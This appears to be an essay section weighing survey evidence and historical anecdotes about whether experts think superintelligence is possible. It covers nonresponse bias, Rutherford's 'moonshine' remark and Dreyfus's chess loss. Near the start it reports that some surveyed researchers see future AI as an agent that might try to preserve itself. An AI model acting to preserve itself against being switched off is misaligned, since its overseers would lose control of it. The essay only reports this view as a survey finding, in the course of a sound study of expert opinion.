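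AI experts disagree about danger roughly along the lines of the positions described earlier. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a questionnaire to about 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool that its users can switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that might try to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety research and wanted AGI sooner.

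About 78% of Field's respondents (77% in the results table) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 42% add up to 119%, at least 19% must have agreed with both, unless different people skipped the two questions. They may have been thinking of catastrophes from weaker AI, or they may just tend to agree with statements. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defines as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

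The safety researchers in the sample were far more worried than the academics and engineers. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. But Field's averages for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most had come from the Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with. None of the nine statements was about whether AGI is possible. Field let people choose "We should never build AGI", but that is a view about policy, and it makes little sense unless AGI is possible.

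Support for safeguards is widespread, but support for a halt depends on how the question is worded. In the AAAI survey, 82% wanted AGI to be under public control, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until people have a way to control it fully. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Last month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed since early 2025, but "slowing or stopping" is also much easier to accept than a halt. LeCun opposes both, and fewer experts now seem to agree with him on this than on language models.

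### People who don't answer

People who think superintelligence is nonsense have little reason to answer a survey about when it will arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of AI in his generation, told Müller and Bostrom that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". He would very probably have answered "never", but he isn't in their figures. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such choices could skew the results and complained that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

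To find out what people who hadn't answered their survey thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did, and their answers didn't lean clearly towards later dates. That is too few replies to support a conclusion, and the most hostile people presumably ignored this email too.

A better approach is to ask how different the silent people would have to be. Let r be the share of people who reply, s the share of those who say never, and u the unknown share of the others who would have said it:

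share of everyone contacted who would say never = r × s + (1 − r) × u

In Etzioni's poll, 41% of the fellows replied, and 25% of those said "never". The share of all the fellows polled who would say "never" could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if none of the nonrespondents would have said it, to 69%, if all of them would have. For "never" to be the majority view, about 68% of the nonrespondents would have had to hold it, nearly three times the share among respondents. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, for most people to doubt that the chance of human-level machines would ever reach 50%, about 71% of the nonrespondents would have had to doubt it, compared with 4% of respondents.

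AI researchers who didn't answer the surveys are unlikely to differ enough from those who did to change the result, so there is strong evidence that most AI researchers consider human-level AI possible. The evidence on superintelligence is weaker because it comes mainly from 80 fellows' replies in 2016. "Never" was a minority answer there too, but a quarter of the fellows (20) gave it, which is too many to call fringe. Nobody knows whether they would say the same today.

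### Philosophers, the humanities and the public

Outside AI research, there is much less evidence that few people call superintelligence impossible. Only 20 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were philosophers. One of their four groups came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Dreyfus gave a keynote and many participants were critical of large claims about the field. The 43 who replied gave a median of 2048 for a 50% chance of human-level machines, two years earlier than the median for the most cited AI researchers. This is mildly surprising, but these people chose to attend a conference about AI and then chose to answer, so their replies don't show what philosophers in general think, let alone historians or scholars of literature.

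Surveys of experts from other fields often ask what AI will be able to do by a set date. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, foreign-policy experts disagreed about what AI would be able to do by 2035. Someone who expects little by then might expect superintelligence in 2100 or not at all.

In a 2024 survey, AI researchers gave on average a 29% chance that no AI would ever have subjective experience, and members of the American public gave 37%, according to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The medians were only 10% and 25%, so a minority who were nearly sure it would never happen pulled the averages up. Asking directly for the probability of "never" is a good method, and pollsters could use it for superintelligence too. But these answers can't be used to estimate the chance that superintelligence will never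 exist, because a machine might outperform everyone without feeling anything.

Recent American polls are about fear and policy. Anadolu Agency's *Anket* describes a Politico poll from this September in which 17% called it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk seriously high and about a third called it moderate. In the same poll, 48% thought AI was already good enough and wanted to suspend its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. People who fear that AI could wipe out humanity presumably think it can become very powerful, although some may have been thinking of weapons or engineered viruses rather than superintelligence. The remaining 30% or so in the Politico poll could include people who think superintelligence is impossible or centuries away, as well as people who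 expect it soon and look forward to it.

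## Why do so few critics claim that superintelligence is impossible?

In 2016, 20 of the 80 AAAI fellows who answered Oren Etzioni's poll said that people would never achieve superintelligence. Very few AI researchers have defended that answer in print. Apart from Landgrebe and Smith, most well-known critics argue about when superintelligence might arrive, which methods could produce it, or what dangers AI poses.

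The claim that superintelligence is impossible may be rare because the evidence is against it, in which case its rarity gives an outsider some evidence that superintelligence is possible. But it may also be rare because it is hard to prove, because critics don't need it, or because people who believe it work in other fields. In that case, its rarity is much better evidence about critics than about machines.

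### Ruling out every design

To show that superintelligence is impossible, a critic has to rule out every way of reaching it, including ways not yet known, whereas arguing that it will come later only requires finding fault with the known methods. In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom described five routes to superintelligence: AI, copying a human brain in software, improving human brains biologically, connecting brains to computers, and linking people and machines into networks that think better as a whole.

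Suppose a critic is 90% sure that each route will fail. If the routes are independent, the chance that they all fail is:

0.9^5 = 0.59

A critic who is 90% confident that each of five independent routes to superintelligence will fail should still see a 41% chance that at least one works. To be 99% sure that all five will fail, the critic would need about 99.8% confidence on each, since 0.998^5 is roughly 0.99.

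The routes probably aren't independent, because the same obstacle could block several of them. If intelligence had a ceiling just above the best human minds, all five would fail. Suppose the critic gives such a ceiling a 50% chance, and thinks that without one each route has an independent 80% chance of failing. The critic is still 90% sure that each route fails (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), but the chance that all five fail rises to 66% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^5). That chance can't exceed the chance that the most promising route fails, so it would be only 90% even if the routes always succeeded or failed together.

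Someone who denies only that *machines* can be superintelligent has fewer routes to rule out, since a person with an improved brain is not a machine. If the only routes left are AI and brain copying, 90% confidence that each is impossible gives 81% confidence that both are. But there may be other routes. Häggström quotes the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age planner who could predict the wheel would already know how to build one. For the same reason, a critic can't examine designs that nobody has thought of yet, and needs a general principle that rules them all out.

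Hubert Dreyfus thought this demand was unfair. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he quoted two AI researchers who saw no reason to think machines would never reach human intelligence, because nobody had demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle". He rewrote the passage to show that a fifteenth-century alchemist could have made the same argument about the philosopher's stone.

He was right that the lack of a disproof is not evidence of success. The burden of proof gives careful people a reason to avoid the word "impossible", but it doesn't explain why so few experts say "probably impossible", which requires no proof. Hardly any of Müller and Bostrom's respondents took that view of human-level machines, so most presumably had some positive reason to expect them.

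### The example of the brain

Many critics probably don't claim that superintelligence is impossible because the human brain is intelligent and made of ordinary matter. Anyone who accepts this and still denies that people could build an intelligent machine has to name something that brains have and machines must lack, such as the unknown physics Penrose proposes. People who believe that thinking requires an immaterial soul can reject the premise, but few scientists argue this in print.

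Even Dreyfus accepted the brain as an example of an information-processing device that behaves intelligently. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, quotes him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) as writing that this "seems obvious to common sense". Dreyfus denied only that a *digital* computer could behave intelligently.

Papert read Dreyfus's argument as depending on the claim that brains don't have a finite number of states. In Dreyfus's example of betting on a horse race, a person might consider any of endlessly many facts, such as whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, while a machine would have to leave some out. Papert replied that people leave things out too, and that Dreyfus had compared the machine with an imaginary gambler who never misses anything important.

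Claims of this kind make it hard to deny that machines could match people. A critic who publishes such a denial has to say what machines lack, and then defend a disputed position in physics, mathematics or philosophy. This is probably the main reason why so few scientists do so.

The human brain is a weaker reason to expect machines to surpass people than to expect them to match people. A machine that combined the abilities of the best person in every field would equal each of them in their own field without exceeding any. The brain shows that matter can reach the top of the human range, but a critic could accept this and still claim that intelligence can go no higher.

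Scott Alexander gives a reason to doubt such a ceiling in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He thinks human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger, and even a little like insect brains. If enlarging a simple brain produced human intelligence, it would be odd if enlarging it further did nothing. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's.

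Game-playing programs are better evidence, because AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess, Go and shogi, which shows that human ability is not a general upper limit. A critic would have to argue that science, strategy or politics has a limit near human ability that chess lacks, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do for forecasting and persuasion.

### Rutherford, Dreyfus and the denials nobody remembers

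Critics may also be cautious because experts who called things impossible have often ended up looking foolish. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Alexander half-jokingly applies the law to Stuart Russell, who says that superintelligence is possible.

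The standard example is the "moonshine" remark that Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a newspaper. He later recalled that he was at a traffic light in London when he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. Most accounts date this to the day after the speech, but Szilard remembered only that it was around that autumn.

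Szilard didn't know which element would work. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. He couldn't interest other physicists in the idea, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Fission was discovered in 1938, and a reactor first produced electricity in 1951 (Europhysics News, 2011).

Rutherford's claim was narrower than people usually remember. In the *Times* report of his speech, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called one method, firing protons at atoms, "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", which was correct. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported in New Zealand that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, without mentioning that he was discussing one method.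 But another account of the speech has Rutherford going further and saying of commercially useful atomic energy, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

He may not have been entirely candid, either. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played this down to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous denial is weak evidence of how well experts forecast.

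The other favourite story is that Dreyfus said computers couldn't play chess and then lost to one. He was replying to Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that the program by Simon and his colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice, and wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

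In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), by a chess coach, calls him "simply a beginner". When a newsletter printed the game beside his remark about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact and made no prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have stated it if he had known a strong program was about to appear.

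Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but in the same paper he put chess in a class of activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and wrote that significant progress there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He was wrong about this, because Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. That was also thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Dreyfus did correctly expect that a player who could use a machine to work out the variations would be a formidable opponent.

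People who predict a late date, rather than impossibility, can be just as wrong. Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that the year before Deep Blue's match with Garry Kasparov, he told his students computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players.

These stories are a biased sample, because people retell denials that failed and forget the ones that held up. A rarely retold example is from 1775, when the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines and supposed methods for squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. It was right about all four, although mathematicians didn't prove that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882.

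Suppose experts deny that something is possible 1,000 times and are right 950 times. If people keep retelling 40 of the 50 mistakes and only 10 of the correct denials, 80% of the famous denials will be wrong, even though experts were right 95% of the time. Clarke's law could therefore fit the anecdotes and still be a poor guide to how reliable experts are. The first half of the law is also hard to test, because waiting can't refute a claim that something is possible unless the claim includes a date.

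The reason behind a denial is a better guide. A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, which is supported by an enormous amount of evidence. Similarly, Alexander wouldn't give faster-than-light travel an even chance by 2100 because it seems physically impossible, but he knew of no such obstacle to AGI. Rutherford and Dreyfus reasoned mainly from the failure of methods they knew. Most denials of superintelligence resemble theirs more than they resemble the denial of perpetual motion, and this is a modest reason to distrust them.

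Dreyfus's own comparison of AI with alchemy illustrates this. The alchemists failed because chemistry can't turn lead into gold. But as Dreyfus noted, people eventually did get gold from lead by changing the nucleus instead. A critic could have been right that the alchemists' methods were hopeless and still been wrong to call the result impossible.

### When a date is enough

Most critics are arguing against something specific, such as a frightening headline, an inflated share price or a proposed law, and rarely need to show that superintelligence is impossible. Suppose a critic opposes a rule that would apply for ten years and sees a 2% chance that superintelligence arrives in that time. Proving that it can never arrive would only lower the 2% to zero. This would hardly strengthen the case against the rule, and the critic would have to defend a far stronger claim.

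The Carnegie Endowment (2023), for example, argued that AI was a more incremental step than many people thought, part of a decades-long growth in the role of mathematics and data. It also credited the scientific discoveries "supposedly made by AI" to the scientists who had reframed old problems so that AI could handle them. That account looks much weaker after this year's AI results in mathematics, but neither point implied that superintelligence was impossible.

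The computer scientist Michael Littman went further and called it futile to study AGI safety before anyone understands AGI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him comparing it to engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". The comparison seems to assume that AGI will eventually be built, as cars were.

Some people who fear superintelligence also doubt today's methods. Russell, who has signed a call to prohibit it, said in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that large language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau".

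One of Alexander's readers says that when he tells believers they exaggerate how likely AGI is in the near term, they answer that even a small probability makes it worth studying. He agrees, and they go back to talking as if it were about to arrive. This irritates him, though he is happy for people to work on the problem. He objects to their confidence, and he can do so without any view on what is possible in the long run.

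People who expect superintelligence in fifty years still have to answer Russell's point that preparations might take that long, but people who think it impossible don't. If critics chose their positions mainly for convenience, we would expect more of them to have switched to "impossible" as forecasts moved closer and "centuries away" became hard to defend.

Most critics who argue about timing don't seem to privately believe that superintelligence is impossible. The well-known people who changed their minds either changed their predicted dates or became more worried, and none of them started claiming that it is impossible.

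### Who speaks, and what they stand to lose

People who think AI can't succeed seldom spend their careers on it. Suppose 30% of science graduates think human-level AI is impossible, and that the other 70% are five times as likely to become AI researchers. The share of AI researchers who think it impossible would then be:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5) = 8%

A perfectly conducted poll of the field would report 8%, although nearly a third of the people who could have entered it disagreed. Nobody has measured the real numbers, which could be less lopsided. AI researchers also know more about AI than other graduates, and some may have entered the field doubtful and changed their minds for good reasons.

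Money has a similar effect. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei didn't sign the 2025 call for a prohibition, and *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* quotes Russell as saying that investors won't tolerate anyone who has second thoughts. They would presumably be even less tolerant of someone who said superintelligence was impossible. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and that governments now concentrate on speculative future systems.

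But interests can also push researchers towards denial. Russell accuses some of his colleagues of this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His main example is a 2016 report by AI100, a long-running study of AI hosted by Stanford University. The report said that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible".

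Russell objects that the researchers who said AI would never reach its goal gave no argument or evidence. He compares them to leading cancer biologists who suddenly announce that they have always known there would never be a cure. He suspects that they felt AI was under attack and united to defend it out of tribalism, but he finds it odd to defend a field by saying that it will never succeed.

The criticism of the sentence is fair, but the explanation for why it was written is more doubtful. The sentence includes the word "probably" and contrasts real AI with the movies. Russell believed this was the first time serious AI researchers had said such a thing in public. But "never" had been a popular answer in the AI@50 vote ten years earlier, so some of the report's authors may simply have held an opinion that was common in private.

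Some evidence supports the motive Russell suspects. Yampolskiy reports that after two researchers published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior colleagues contacted them because they worried about its effect on funding. But the colleagues wanted less talk about the danger, and Yampolskiy doesn't report that they denied anything.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, has examined scepticism as a political tool more systematically. Yampolskiy adopts his distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. Baum drew on the example of the tobacco industry, which spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. He warned that AI companies could do the same with help from experts, because some of those best placed to judge the danger also build the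 technology.

In 2018 Baum found only hints that this was happening. He thought academics might be more inclined to doubt that superintelligence was possible, because the field's broken promises had already led to "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed. He expected companies to focus on questioning whether it was dangerous, although he thought they might also deny that it was possible, or express concern about it to look responsible.

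Eight years later, the leading companies have rarely denied that superintelligence is possible. Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown, but the head of its AI work says that superintelligence is arriving. A company that tells investors it is building superintelligence can't easily tell regulators that it's impossible. Academics' motive for denial has weakened too. Baum noted that researchers have less reason to protect the field's reputation during a boom, and the boom has since grown much larger.

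Critics outside the field have their own reasons to hope that AI fails. Papert quotes Dreyfus as admitting that highly intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing to phenomenologists and existentialists", the philosophers whose views Dreyfus shared. Baum suggested that the prospect of superintelligence could also threaten people's sense of self-worth.

These motives should produce plenty of denial, and it isn't hard to find in informal writing such as blog comments. One reader told Alexander that narrow AI won't lead to a superintelligence, because "There's no becoming self aware in the algorithms." Blog comments aren't peer reviewed, and surveys of experts don't include the people who write them, so the claim is probably more common among the public than in the published debate.

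### How much the rarity counts as evidence

Even if superintelligence were impossible, it would not be very surprising that few critics say so. Impossibility would still be hard to prove, critics could still make most of their case by arguing about timelines, and AI would still attract people who believed in superintelligence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is possible, and then learns that few critics deny it. If the chance of finding so few deniers is 90% when superintelligence is possible and 60% when it isn't, the outsider should move from 50% to 60% (0.45 / 0.75). The number of critics who deny it is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

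The brain and the game-playing programs are much better evidence because they are facts about what matter and machines can do, regardless of what critics say. The brain makes it very hard to deny that human-level machines are possible. The programs show that machines can far surpass people in at least some fields. Neither proves that one system could surpass people in nearly all fields, and the failed denials of the past add only a little evidence.

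A critic arguing for impossibility should therefore concentrate on that remaining step. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed, without examining every possible design, that no heat engine can exceed a certain efficiency, which depends only on the temperatures between which it works. A comparable limit on intelligence, close to the human level and in fields that matter, would be a strong argument against superintelligence, but nobody has found one.
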